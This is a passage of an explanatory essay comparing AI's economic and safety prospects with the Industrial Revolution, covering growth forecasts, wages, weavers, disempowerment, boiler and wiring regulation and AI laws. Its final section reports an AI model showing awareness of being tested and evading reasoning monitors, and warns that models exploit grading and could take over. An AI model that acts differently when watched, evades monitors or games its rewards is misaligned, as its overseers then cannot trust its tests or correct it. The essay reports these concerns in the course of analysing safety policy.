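3. Someone buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
4. AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy much of the value.
5. Technology itself improves explosively because AI automates research.

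The slow adoption of AI by most firms counts against the first assumption. The second assumption is the weak-links argument seen from the customer's side. If food and films become almost free, people may spend most of their money on nursing care and beachfront houses, and fast growth in food and film production would then add little to overall economic growth.

Listing the assumptions separately makes explosive growth look less likely than it may be. Five independent assumptions with a 70% chance each would all hold only 17% of the time, but these aren't independent, because AI that could automate research would probably be good at automating much else. The fifth assumption may not be necessary either, because in the formula for a fully automated economy, growth is 20% without further inventions as long as the machines are productive enough.

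Moll and Imas also recommend estimating how rich people will be before working out the growth rate. Growth of only 4.7% a year would make people twice as rich in 15 years, while 16.6% would make them ten times as rich in 15 years and a hundred times as rich in 30. This is a useful check on careless forecasts but a weaker argument against fast growth, since a weaver in 1800 would have found today's incomes just as hard to believe. Their own baseline of 4 to 5% is already about twice Britain's fastest growth during industrialisation.

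In August 2026 Moll and Andrew Ho bet $240,000 on this view against $60,000 from Samuel Albanie, Tom Cohen and William MacAskill, a philosopher who co-wrote the Forethought study of AI's three feedback loops. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms. MacAskill's side wins if American output per head rises by at least 15% within a year by the end of 2033. The rise must be above the previous peak, so a rebound from a recession doesn't count, and AI systems aren't counted as people. At these odds, MacAskill's side of the bet is worth taking for anyone who puts the chance of such a rise above 20%. The bet doesn't test milder forecasts. If growth reached 10%, Moll would win even though his baseline would be badly wrong.

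Anthropic's economists, including Charles Jones, who developed the weak-links model with Tonetti, have published scenarios that cover both views. In the modest scenario of *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth by 2030. In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by then, growth reaches 15% a year, and labour's share of income falls from 60% to 45%. The median American adult the economists surveyed expected something in between, with output up by 8% by 2030.

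In October, Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, told the annual meetings of the International Monetary Fund and World Bank that the company's model projected that American output would rise to $44 trillion by 2030 under certain conditions, from a little over $30 trillion now. That is growth of roughly 10% a year. The Chinese news service Cailian Press (2026) reports that Clark admitted this sounded wildly exaggerated. He added that, according to economic theory, growth this large would need new industries and inventions.

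### A new method of invention

If AI could supply those inventions, it would resemble the Industrial Revolution more deeply than it would by replacing labour. The philosopher Alfred North Whitehead wrote in 1925 that the greatest invention of the nineteenth century was "the invention of the method of invention". Crafts similarly saw the essence of the Industrial Revolution as a new way of inventing rather than any one machine. John Smeaton's careful engine tests and the monthly reports on Cornish engines were early examples, and companies later set up research laboratories. This would explain why growth continued after steam engines had stopped improving much, since engineers could use the same methods on dynamos and dyes.

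Kishtainy thinks AI is both a general-purpose technology and a new method of invention. *The Third Great Transition* (Galor, 2026) is named for a move from "human-bound" innovation to autonomous innovation by AI. Unlike an invention such as the light bulb, a better method of finding ideas can keep raising growth for as long as there are ideas to find.

Results from 2026 make it much more plausible that AI could speed up economic growth as industrialisation did. In Epoch AI's *AI in 2040*, one speaker would "not be that surprised" if AI solved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, within five years. The conjecture had gone unproved since 1859, until a proof came with AI's help in November 2026. Moll and Imas cite OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, as a sign that the explosion in capabilities has begun. Clark (2026) said in *Import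 AI 477* that AI has started to operate at the frontier of human science, sometimes on its own, and told an audience of economists and bankers to expect rapid change.

These achievements show that AI can find ideas that had escaped the best human experts for generations, but they are much weaker evidence about economic output. A mathematician can publish a proof as soon as a computer has checked it, while a chemist with a promising drug must still make it and test it on patients. Research therefore has weak links too. If trials take half the time needed to develop a drug, instant discovery only doubles the pace.

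The effect on growth also depends on how much AI increases the flow of useful ideas. Suppose new ideas now add one percentage point a year to growth in a country that grows by 2%. If AI tripled the flow, growth would be 4%, close to Moll and Imas's baseline. Reaching 15% through ideas alone would require fourteen times the current flow, year after year. Trammell and Korinek likewise find that automating research would speed up a transformation but might not bring one about without automated production. AI that speeds up its own development could supply many more ideas, though much of the increase would be in ideas about AI.

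### Why the two sides don't persuade each other

These arguments have been around for years, and they rarely change anyone's mind. Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) describes a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022 with 80 AI experts and 89 superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records. The median expert gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 5%. The two groups then read each other's reasoning, with rewards for explaining their own clearly and for predicting what the other side would say. Afterwards the experts' median was still 25%, and the superforecasters' had fallen to 2.5%.

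The institute tried again with 22 people who disagreed about AI. They spent 20 to 80 hours over two months learning to summarise the other side's arguments to its satisfaction, but their views still didn't converge. Asterisk concludes that the arguments on both sides are weak, so people rely on beliefs they have formed over a lifetime, mostly from things unrelated to AI. Jones and Tonetti's model illustrates the problem, because growth rises past 20% and towards infinity under some assumptions but continues as usual under others, and the model can't show which assumptions are true.

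Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief, evidence that is twice as likely in a world heading for explosive growth as in one that is not would raise the superforecasters' 2.5% to about 5% and the experts' 25% to 40%. The same evidence would therefore widen the gap between them from 22.5 to about 35 percentage points. Evidence twenty times as likely would bring the superforecasters to 34% and the experts to 87%.

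AI's progress since 2022 should count as fairly strong evidence, but mainly about what AI can do. Moll and Imas now agree with the technologists about AI's capabilities but still expect single-digit growth. Rinehart likewise wrote in *Transformative Growth with AI Is Likely. Explosive Growth Is Science Fiction* (2024) that AI could change the world without explosive growth. The dispute has moved from AI to the economy around it, on which there is less new data.

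AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) traces forecasts of between 0.1% and 30% in extra yearly growth to three assumptions, and argues that people can already test the predictions that follow from each. A good test would be whether labour's share of income falls for a sustained period. This would show that production was starting to depend less on people, and it could happen before growth itself sped up.

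Wachter and Wachter (2026) calculate in *What Investment Data Implies About the AI Transition* that current spending on AI implies between 5 and 58 percentage points of extra cumulative growth by 2030. The low end would mean a few good years for the economy, and the high end would be close to explosive growth. Even a precise figure would only measure what investors expect, and they can be wrong, as British investors were in 1845 when they expected far more from the railways than they got.

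## What machines did to wages and to workers' power

Even if AI makes economies grow much faster, most people's wages may not keep up. The standard example of wages lagging behind growth is early industrial Britain. In *Engels' pause*, Allen (2009) found that output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages (what wages could buy) rose by only 12%. Over the next sixty years, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%. Allen named the earlier period after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English factory towns in 1845.

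### A shortage of capital

Allen's figures for shorter periods show that wages stood completely still for about thirty years:

| Period | Output per worker, growth in % a year | Real wages, growth in % a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.26 | 0.39 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.63 | 0.00 |
| 1830–1860 | 1.12 | 0.86 |
| 1860–1900 | 1.03 | 1.61 |

Allen's explanation is that Britain was short of capital. Imagine a town with 100 weavers and 100 looms. Someone finds a way for each weaver to mind two looms, so 50 weavers can now work all 100. Weavers compete for those jobs and wages fall, while each loom earns its owner more. If the owners spend their profits on more looms, the town eventually has 200, every weaver has work again, and wages can rise.

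Britain needed houses, streets and drains for its growing towns as well as machines. Workers saved almost nothing, so the money had to come from the rich. Allen estimates that business owners saved 19.6% of their profits and landowners 13.8% of their rents. The share of national income that went into investment was therefore roughly

$$0.196\,\phi_K+0.138\,\phi_T,$$

where $\phi_K$ is the share of profits in national income and $\phi_T$ the share of rents. In the late eighteenth century these were about 20% and 22%, which gives investment of 7%. By the middle of the nineteenth they were about 42% and 10%, which gives almost 10%. On this account, income had to shift from workers to owners before the country could build enough capital. Once it had, wages grew along with output.

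Allen fitted the model only to the division of income in 1770 and 1860, but it also reproduced the timing of the changes in between, which is decent evidence for it. However, the mechanism requires a country's own rich to pay for all its investment. AI companies can borrow from pension funds around the world, so wages don't have to stagnate to pay for data centres. But if compute stays scarce, its owners could take much of the gain from AI, as the loom owners did in the example.

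### Were the machines to blame?

Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, recalculated the growth of output per worker as 39% instead of 46%. He also found that wages rose by 27% between 1770 and 1840 relative to the cost of living, and by 40% relative to the prices of the goods and services that Britain produced, almost as much as the 44% rise in output per worker.

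The second measure is the right one for working out who got the income. If a mill hand receives 60% of the value of the cloth she makes, and cloth gets cheaper while bread gets more expensive, she can afford less bread even though her share hasn't changed. By Crafts's estimates, labour's share of national income was 61% in 1770 and 60% in 1860. Profits' share rose from 17% to 31% at the expense of landowners, whose share fell from 22% to under 9%.

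Much of the workers' trouble may have come from the price of food. The Economist's *The jobs apocalypse* (2026) blames war and grain tariffs, and concludes that the villains were "politicians, not machines". ITIF adds bad harvests and debts from the Napoleonic Wars. Allen knew these explanations but set them aside because his model worked without them. That is a weak reason, since a model can fit the facts and still leave out a real cause.

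But the machines were partly responsible. Part of the gap between Crafts's two measures arose because machines made British exports such as cotton cloth so cheap, and foreign customers got much of the benefit.

Population growth may also help explain the pause in wages. *The Race Between Population and Technology* (Crafts and Mills, 2020) estimates that before 1760 England's population could grow by only 0.4% a year without pushing wages down. After 1760 the limit was 1.5%, but earlier marriage and fewer deaths from smallpox and typhus brought actual growth up to that limit by the end of the Napoleonic Wars. Without these changes in marriage and mortality, real wages in the model grow by 1.15% a year between 1780 and 1840 instead of 0.15%, which would have roughly doubled them. This figure is rough because the model leaves out any effect of population on invention. But in Allen's very different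 model, most of the pause also disappears if the population stops growing.

AI systems that can do people's jobs would affect wages much as a large influx of new workers would. So even if population growth explains the earlier pause, AI could cause another while populations in rich countries are growing slowly.

The *Financial Times* columnist Sarah O'Connor (2026) doubts that wage statistics are the right place to look for lessons. The data are patchy, and many of the fiercest disputes of the time were about health, hours, child labour and independence. National averages also don't show what happened to particular trades.

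### The spinners and the handloom weavers

In the early 1700s, spinning 100 pounds of cotton by hand took over 50,000 hours. By about 1795, powered machines had cut that to 300 hours (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024, *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*). The cheap yarn created a boom in weaving, which was still done by hand, mostly at home. Allen (2017), in *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom*, estimates that between 1793 and 1817 weavers earned 93% more on average than they would have without the boom.

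High earnings also made it profitable to replace hand weavers with machines. William Horrocks's power loom of 1802 sent the shuttle across only 35 times a minute, while a good hand weaver averaged 65. It could compete because it ran for longer hours, its operators were women on lower pay, and hand weavers had become so expensive. Allen calculates that if weavers had still earned what they did around 1770, the loom would have needed a speed of about 70 to compete, which engineers took almost two more decades to reach. Irish linen supports the argument, since weavers in Ulster, where wages were low, still worked by hand in the 1840s, and power looms spread there only after the famine had made labour scarce.

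| Year | Handloom weavers in cotton | Weekly earnings (pence) | Power looms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1806 | 184,000 | 240 | Very few |
| 1820 | 240,000 | 99 | 14,150 |
| Early 1830s | 200,000–250,000 | 75 | 100,000 |

By 1850 only 43,000 handloom weavers were left. Acemoglu and Johnson attribute the weavers' ruin to the power loom, which is convincing for the 1820s and later. But earnings had already fallen by more than half by 1820, when there were still seventeen hand weavers for every power loom. Weaving was easy to learn and cheap to take up, so many newcomers had joined the trade when pay was good, and soldiers returning from the wars probably added to their number.

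Simple arithmetic shows why the first machines helped weavers and the later ones hurt them. Suppose a piece of cloth costs 10 to make, 6 for spinning and 4 for weaving, and that halving the price doubles sales. If machines cut the cost of spinning to 1, the cloth costs 5, people buy twice as much, and there is work for twice as many weavers. If power looms then cut both the labour and the cost of weaving by three-quarters, the cloth costs 2 and sales rise 2.5 times. But each piece needs only a quarter of the weaving labour, so employment in weaving falls by 37.5%.

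So automating one task tends to help the people who do the next one if customers buy much more when the price falls, machines can't yet do the next task, and newcomers can't easily take it up. If AI makes legal research very cheap, more people might go to court and hire barristers. Handloom weavers had several decades between the arrival of spinning machines and the general use of power looms. Barristers may have much less time, because an AI model that improves at research is probably improving at drafting arguments too.

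Hand spinners did badly. Schneider's *A Historical Episode of Job-Destroying Technology* finds that in Britain as a whole, weaving did not soon absorb the workers that spinning machines displaced. Acemoglu and Johnson cite an older history in which it did, and that may have been true in Lancashire. Around 1770, hand spinning of wool, flax and cotton employed about 700,000 people, or 8% of Britain's population, nearly all of them women and children. In 1851 spinning factories employed less than 1%, and over half of their workers were men and boys. When a government commission surveyed 1,563 parishes in the 1830s, 14% reported no work for women and 34% reported little or only irregular work. The loss of hand spinning can't explain all of this shortage, since threshing machines and population growth had also made farm work scarcer. Still, the episode is a serious counterexample to the claim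 that technology has never caused lasting unemployment.

### What Acemoglu and Johnson conclude for AI

Acemoglu and Johnson argue that higher productivity does not automatically raise wages. A machine can raise the average output of a firm's workers while making an additional worker worth less to the firm. They think automation raises wages only if it increases hiring in related work, as spinning machines did for weavers, or comes with new tasks for people, which were rare in Britain before the railways. *What Can the Early Industrial Revolution Teach Us About Technology and Work*, from the MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative, concludes from this that workers will probably share the gains from AI if companies use it to create new tasks, but may lose jobs or face closer surveillance if companies use it mainly to automate.

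Acemoglu and Johnson also argue that workers need bargaining power. Before 1832 fewer than one British man in ten could vote, and for much of the period workers could not legally form unions. Between 1806 and 1820 cotton factories became far more productive, but their workers' weekly pay rose only from 121 to 124 pence. The argument is plausible, but the vote can't have been essential to wage growth, because real wages began to rise in the 1840s, decades before Parliament gave the vote to large numbers of working men in 1867 and 1884.

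Workers without votes or unions sometimes broke machines. Spinners did so in the 1770s. In 1811 knitters around Nottingham began smashing stocking frames in the name of an invented leader, Ned Ludd. Most of these frames were an old type, and the knitters objected mainly to employers who used them to make shoddy goods and cut pay. Luddites further north attacked newer machines that did replace people. Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death, and the authorities hanged 17 Luddites, according to Slugger O'Toole's *Artificial Intelligence and the Engels' Pause* (2026).

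### AI and jobs so far

The evidence that AI is already reducing employment is strongest for young workers. In 2025 the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and two Stanford colleagues studied the records of ADP, which runs the payroll for millions of American workers. They compared occupations highly exposed to AI, such as programming and customer service, with less exposed ones, after accounting for changes that affected a whole firm. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the most exposed occupations fell by 16% relative to the least exposed. The fall was concentrated in jobs where AI replaces work rather than assisting with it.

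Esposito and Zhang summarise this study and several others. The data firm Revelio Labs repeated the analysis with online career profiles and by August 2026 found a gap of 20% for the youngest workers and 7% for workers of all ages. A study of nearly all American job advertisements up to March 2025 found that after ChatGPT's release, advertisements for routine roles fell by 13% and those for analytical, technical and creative roles rose by 20%.

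Other studies find almost no effect. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys about chatbot use in 11 exposed occupations to Danish government records of pay and hours. Two years after people began using the tools, the effect on both was close to zero, and they could rule out effects larger than 2%. In Esposito and Zhang's comparison of American industries, existing workplaces in the more exposed industries lost slightly more jobs, but the difference was well within the margin of error.

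These results are compatible. If people aged 22 to 25 hold a tenth of the jobs in an occupation, a 16% fall in their employment lowers the total by only 1.6%, which would be hard to see in industry-wide statistics. Firms may also find it easier to stop hiring beginners than to dismiss experienced staff. Denmark's labour market is different, and the Danish study covers the chatbots of 2023 and 2024, which could do much less than today's agents.

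AI may not be the only cause of the young workers' losses. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and software companies had hired too many people during the pandemic. *The Economist* notes that American graduates were struggling before ChatGPT appeared, and that in May 2026 the share of working-age people in rich countries who had jobs was at a record high. AI has probably reduced hiring of young people in some office jobs but had little effect on total employment so far.

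### Could people go the way of horses?

The economist David Ricardo told Parliament in 1819 that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour. Two years later he wrote in a letter that if machines could do all the work people did, there would be "no demand for labor". Machines have already replaced the labour of horses in this way.

Steam engines at first created more work for horses, which carried goods to and from the railway stations. The number of working horses in Britain peaked at about 3.25 million in 1901, more than a century after Watt's engine. Then lorries, buses and tractors took over most of the horses' remaining work, and by 1924 there were fewer than two million. The economic historian Gregory Clark points out that there was always some wage at which every horse could have kept its job, but that wage was too low to pay for the horse's feed.

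People would be in the same position if four things were true:

1. Machines can do almost everything that anyone will pay for, including any new work people might move into.
2. They can do it for less than it costs a person to live.
3. Companies can keep building more of them. While machines are scarce, their owners will use them where they are most valuable and leave other work to people.
4. People have no other income.

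The second condition could hold for manual work if robots become as good as some expect. In Davidson and Hadshar's example, a robot that costs $100,000 does the work of six people. If it lasted five years and cost nothing to run, it would do one person's work for about $3,300 a year, and nobody would pay a person much more than that for the same job.

The first condition is harder to meet, because a horse had little to offer except muscle, while people can move to work that machines do badly, and customers may still prefer a human nurse, priest or footballer. Such jobs could pay very well in a rich economy, though there might not be enough of them for everyone who needed one. The fourth condition marks the biggest difference from horses, because people can own shares in AI companies or vote to tax them.

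### Votes, welfare and the need for workers

That safeguard works only if people keep their political power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that they might not, because governments serve their people partly out of need. Industrial states needed millions of people to run factories, pay taxes, staff offices and fight wars. People could strike or refuse to serve, which gave governments a reason to offer them votes, schools and pensions. Britain, for example, extended the vote to almost all men and many women in 1918, near the end of a war that had depended on both.

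AI could remove a government's need for its people's taxes and labour. The government could raise most of its revenue from AI companies and use machines as clerks, police and soldiers, so it would lose little by ignoring the public. In the process Kulveit and his co-authors describe, companies and ministries replace people because their rivals do, and each replacement leaves people with less they can threaten to withhold. Their argument doesn't assume that an AI rebels or that anyone plans a coup. People with less income would also have less influence over the laws that might restore it.

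One objection is that the link between work and political power has always been loose. The Soviet Union needed its workers badly and never gave them a free election. In 1819, when cotton was Britain's leading industry, troops broke up a crowd of perhaps 60,000 people demanding reform in Manchester and killed several of them. Pensioners do little paid work, yet they are among the most powerful groups in many democracies. A defender of the argument can reply that pensioners benefit from institutions that workers won, and that nobody has seen how those institutions fare when hardly anyone works.

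Oil states are a partial test, since their governments can fund themselves from oil instead of taxing wages. Many are autocracies, but Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one. This suggests that people who already have votes, courts and a free press could keep them, at least for a while. As O'Connor points out, British workers in the early industrial period had no universal suffrage, legal unions or modern welfare state, while most workers in rich countries now have all three. Today's workers could use these to secure a share of AI's profits before their labour loses its value.

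The argument is stronger for soldiers and police than for the economy as a whole. Replacing nearly all workers would probably take decades, which would give voters time to notice and respond. A government would need to automate far fewer jobs to stop depending on its army's consent. In February 1917 the Tsar fell after soldiers in Petrograd refused to keep firing on crowds and joined them. A government with obedient machines in place of soldiers would not face the risk of such a mutiny, even if most of its citizens still had jobs.

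## How dangerous industrial technologies were made safer

Industrial machines also injured and killed people. Steam boilers burst, unfenced shafts caught children by their clothes, and badly insulated wires started fires. People learned to make all three much safer, though their first remedies usually failed. Several governments have now passed safety laws for AI, and the earlier failures help show where such laws go wrong.

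### Steamboat boilers

Most steamboats on the Mississippi and other western rivers of the United States had high-pressure boilers. Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994), in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, cite an estimate that steamboat explosions killed about 3,270 people across the country between 1816 and 1848. Most explosions happened at or near a dock. The main shaft drove the pumps that fed water to the boilers, so the pumps stopped when the boat did, but the crew kept up steam to save time. As the water level fell, the exposed metal overheated and weakened.

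Steamboat crews knew that low water in a boiler was dangerous but not why. One popular theory was that the water split into hydrogen and oxygen, and the hydrogen exploded. In 1830 an explosion on the *Helen McGregor* killed about 60 people near Memphis, and the Treasury paid the Franklin Institute, a society for applied science in Philadelphia, to investigate. Between 1831 and 1836 its researchers blew up test boilers in a quarry. They disproved the hydrogen theory and showed that a boiler could burst without any sudden rise in pressure. Few people on the rivers heard about the findings, because the institute printed only 500 copies of the report outside its own journal.

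In April 1838 the steamboat *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati, killing 151 people, and Congress passed the first federal safety law. Inspectors had to examine boilers twice a year, but the law set no criteria, and their only income was a $5 fee from the boat's owner. Many inspections were cursory and some were fraudulent. The law also treated an explosion as evidence of negligence, but few victims sued, partly because many owners had no money to pay damages.

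Congress tried again in 1852 and created a federal inspection service at the government's expense. Inspectors tested each boiler every year with water at one and a half times its working pressure. They also licensed engineers and pilots. Every boat needed a safety valve in a locked case to prevent tampering.

In the eight years after the 1852 law, the average rate of explosions per mile travelled on the western rivers was 74% lower than in the eight years before. Part of this fall would have happened anyway, because boilers had been getting safer for decades and a new type of pump that kept working while a boat was stopped had just come into wide use. Langlois and colleagues extended the earlier trend to estimate the rate without the law, and the actual rate was about 60% below their estimate.

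They find no effect of the 1838 law. That result is less secure, because there were less than half as many explosions per mile in 1839–44 as in 1833–38, and they attribute the drop to other causes in their model. They also suggest that federal research may have done more for safety than inspection did. This is plausible, since the Patent Office published long extracts from the Franklin Institute's report in 1849 and printed 10,000 copies, but their statistics don't measure research.

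Factory boilers remained dangerous for much longer. More than 2,000 American boilers exploded in the 1880s, according to *The True Harnessing of Steam*, from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME). Insurers such as the Hartford Steam Boiler company inspected the boilers they covered, but no state had a legal code. In March 1905 an explosion destroyed a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, and killed 58 people. Massachusetts then wrote boiler rules. A former member of the state's boiler board chaired the committee that drew up a national code, according to *Invention & Technology*, and ASME published the code in 1915. Many states later made it law.

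### Inspectors in the mills

Britain's first factory act, in 1802, protected apprentices in cotton mills. Magistrates were supposed to appoint two visitors a year to check the mills in their area. According to Innes's *Origins of the Factory Acts*, magistrates stopped appointing visitors, those who served rarely reported, and mill owners increasingly failed to register. Sir Robert Peel, who had promoted the act, was one of the few who still registered. Parliament passed further acts, including one in 1831 that again had no means of enforcement.

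The *Factories Act 1833* banned most textile mills from employing children under nine and limited the hours of older ones. It also created four paid inspectors, who could enter a mill whenever it was running, day or night, and question people under oath. UK Parliament's *The 1833 Factory Act* notes that four men were far too few for 4,000 mills, and that many owners evaded the law. An inspector working alone and visiting one mill every working day would have needed more than three years to see his share.

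The rules on age were also easy to evade. A surgeon had to certify that a child had the strength and appearance of a nine-year-old, but until 1844 any local surgeon could do this. That year Parliament let the inspectors choose the surgeons. It also made owners fence dangerous machinery and report accidents.

Children under 13 made up 13.4% of textile mill workers in 1835 and 4.7% in 1838, but by 1869 their share was back above 10%. The economic historian Carolyn Tuttle reports that scholars disagree about how much the law contributed to such declines, since fines were small and enforcement was weak. Some of the drop by 1838 probably came from younger children passing as 13.

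The effect of the rules on machinery is hard to measure. Kipling and Gow report in *Legislation and Accident Prevention* that an official committee looked for numerical proof in 1911 and found none, because too many other things had changed. But they have no doubt that serious accidents became much rarer. One steelworks had about two deaths a month in 1911, and thirty years later more than two a year would have caused alarm there.

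### Fires and shocks

Fire insurers wrote the first American rules for electric wiring because they paid for the damage. One group found that electrical fires had broken out in 23 of the 65 New England mills it insured. New York's insurers published their rules in October 1881, according to Mike Holt Enterprises' *NEC* (1999). Others followed, and by 1896 the country had five incompatible codes.

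*125 and Counting* (Earley, 2021) describes how Professor F. B. Crocker called a meeting that March to agree on a single electrical code. Insurers, electrical companies, architects and fire engineers attended. They were wary of being too strict, and complained in their minutes that London's rules would "stagnate the whole business". They sent a draft to 1,200 people in the United States and Europe and published the National Electrical Code in 1897.

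Even well-installed wiring was unsafe if the switches and sockets were faulty. William Merrill, an electrical inspector at the Chicago World's Fair of 1893, opened a laboratory the next year to test these fittings, with $350 worth of equipment (Brady, *129 Years*). Insurers and manufacturers paid for the early tests at the laboratory, which became Underwriters Laboratories. By 1899 the National Board of Fire Underwriters' *National Electrical Code* came with a list of approved fittings, which anyone who wanted fire insurance had good reason to use.

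Fire insurance did not protect people in the street from the live wires that hung from thousands of poles. In 1884 New York State ordered its largest cities to put their wires underground by November 1885. Nobody could meet the deadline, so the state set up a board to plan the tunnels. Companies won injunctions against the rules, and some blamed the board for refusing to let them repair their wires. According to a history by the City University of New York, a lineman died on the wires in front of thousands of people in October 1889, and his body hung there for more than an hour.

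The city began to tear down dangerous wires. In *United States Illuminating Co. v. Grant*, the New York Supreme Court ruled that the city could do so without warning the companies first, because "human life is more sacred than the forms of legal procedure". The poles were gone within a few years. Regulation of the whole industry came later, when New York and Wisconsin put electric utilities under state commissions in 1907. In 1914, the federal National Bureau of Standards published safety rules for people who worked on power lines.

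### What made learning possible

| Danger | Early remedy that failed | Remedy that worked better | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steamboat boilers | 1838: no standards, and owners paid the inspectors | 1852: federal inspectors and pressure tests | 14 |
| Child labour in mills | 1802: local visitors | 1833: paid inspectors with powers of entry | 31 |
| Electrical fires | 1881 onwards: separate codes | 1897: one national code | 16 |
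| New York's overhead wires | 1884: an impossible deadline | 1889: immediate removal of dangerous wires | 5 |

In each case people could see the harm and work out what caused it, someone with the power to act had a reason to pay for a remedy, and society survived long enough to try again. AI only partly meets these conditions.

Some AI accidents, such as a crash by a driverless car, are as visible as a burst boiler, but many are less obvious. Bad medical advice from a chatbot leaves no wreckage, and a company that loses money through a faulty AI agent may prefer to keep quiet. A legal duty to report accidents helps, but it doesn't guarantee that people will report them. British factories had been reporting accidents for 120 years when, in 1964, officials checked the records against insurance claims and found that about 38% of the accidents that should have been reported were missing.

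The causes of AI failures are easier to find than those of boiler explosions in one way, because a developer can rerun a failed model thousands of times under different conditions, whereas the Franklin Institute needed a new boiler for every explosion. But developers often learn what triggers a failure without learning what happens inside the model, much as boatmen knew that low water could lead to an explosion but not why.

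AI failures often harm outsiders, such as the victim of a cyberattack, who may never learn which model the attacker used. Insurers could push for safety as they did with electrical wiring, but they need a record of losses to set their prices. No such record exists for a catastrophe that has never happened, and no insurer could pay for the worst catastrophes.

The last condition matters most to people who fear that AI could kill or overpower everyone. Suppose each serious accident has a chance $p$ of being too severe to recover from, and each of the others has a chance $q$ of leading to a remedy. The chance that the remedy comes first is

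$$\frac{(1-p)\,q}{p+(1-p)\,q}.$$

If it typically takes about twenty accidents to find a remedy, then $q$, the chance that any one accident leads to the remedy, is 0.05. The remedy then comes before an unrecoverable accident 98% of the time if one accident in a thousand is unrecoverable, 83% if one in a hundred is, and 49% if one in twenty is. For steamboats, $p$, the chance that an accident is unrecoverable, was zero, because even the worst explosion destroyed only one boat.

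### Today's AI laws

At the end of 2026, the main safety laws for advanced AI rely on reports, audits and tests:

| Place | Main duties | When they apply |
|---|---|---|
| California | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | Since January 2026 |
| New York | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours | From January 2027 |
| Illinois | Annual independent audit | Law from January 2027, audits from 2028 |
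| European Union | Test the most powerful general models and report serious incidents | Already in force |
| European Union | Further duties for AI in high-risk uses | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |

The details for California and New York come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), and those for Illinois from Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the postponed European dates.

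The duty to report resembles the one in Britain's 1844 law but covers much less. That law required mills to report any accident that kept a worker away until nine the next morning. The two American laws cover only critical incidents, so they will miss many small failures that could give early warning of large ones.

The safety frameworks have a similar weakness to the steamboat law of 1838, because each company largely decides what counts as safe. The fines are also small. New York's law sets a maximum fine of $1 million for a first violation and applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so a first fine is less than 0.2% of a company's annual revenue.

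Illinois's audits most closely resemble the inspections of 1833 and 1852. How well they work will depend largely on who chooses and pays the auditors. Steamboat inspectors who lived on owners' fees had little reason to fail a boiler, and surgeons whom mill owners could pick had little reason to be strict either. Manufacturers also helped pay for Merrill's tests, but so did insurers, who would lose money if he approved a faulty switch.

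Europe's testing requirement for AI resembles the 1852 requirement to test boilers at one and a half times their working pressure. A boiler that holds at 150 pounds per square inch will almost certainly hold at 100 the next day. AI has no equivalent test, because a model that behaves well under difficult conditions may still misbehave in an easier situation that nobody tried.

### RAND's four analogues

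People who design rules for AI more often look to recent technologies than to boilers. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a study for the American research organisation RAND, examines four. They made the list because influential people had already proposed copying the way they were governed, and because they differ from one another in useful ways. Vermeer compares them on four main criteria:

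| | Nuclear technology | Internet | Encryption | Genetic engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious security or safety risks | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Civilian and military uses | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hard for newcomers to compete | Yes | Less over time | No | No |
| Physical parts that governments can control | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

The right model depends on what AI turns out to be like. If it is very dangerous, expensive to develop and needs equipment that governments can monitor, Vermeer thinks international controls like those for nuclear technology may suit it. If the risks are minimal, the Internet's looser arrangements could be enough. If AI is dangerous but easy to obtain, genetic engineering is the better guide. In the 1970s biologists paused some experiments until they had agreed on safety rules. That worked because the field was small and its members agreed about the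 risks. Agreement on editing human embryos was weaker, and in 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the first gene-edited babies despite the rules.

By these criteria, the most advanced AI now looks most like nuclear technology, because it needs huge data centres full of chips that governments can count. But once a developer publishes a model for anyone to download, the model is more like encryption software, which spread despite American export controls.

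The criteria are mainly about whether governments can control a technology, and they leave out how quickly people can learn to make it safe. Boilers and wiring are more informative about that, because engineers could study thousands of their failures, which would not be possible with nuclear war.

### Machines that pursue aims

All of these comparisons share a weakness. A boiler couldn't detect an inspection and change how it behaved, but an AI system that pursues aims of its own might behave well in tests and differently afterwards. Its developers would then have no small accidents to learn from before it was too late to stop it.

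There are signs of the first step. In its safety report on GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), OpenAI reported that the model showed more signs than its predecessor of knowing when it was being tested. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, said at an event in November 2026 that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". According to Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (2026), the worry is that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that they are learning to exploit the grading. Geoffrey Hinton, who did much of the early work on neural networks, said at the same event that superintelligence is closer than people expected and that nobody knows how to control it. Christiano's three years is a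 personal estimate, but it is shorter than even the fastest case in the table, New York's overhead wires, which took five years to make safer.

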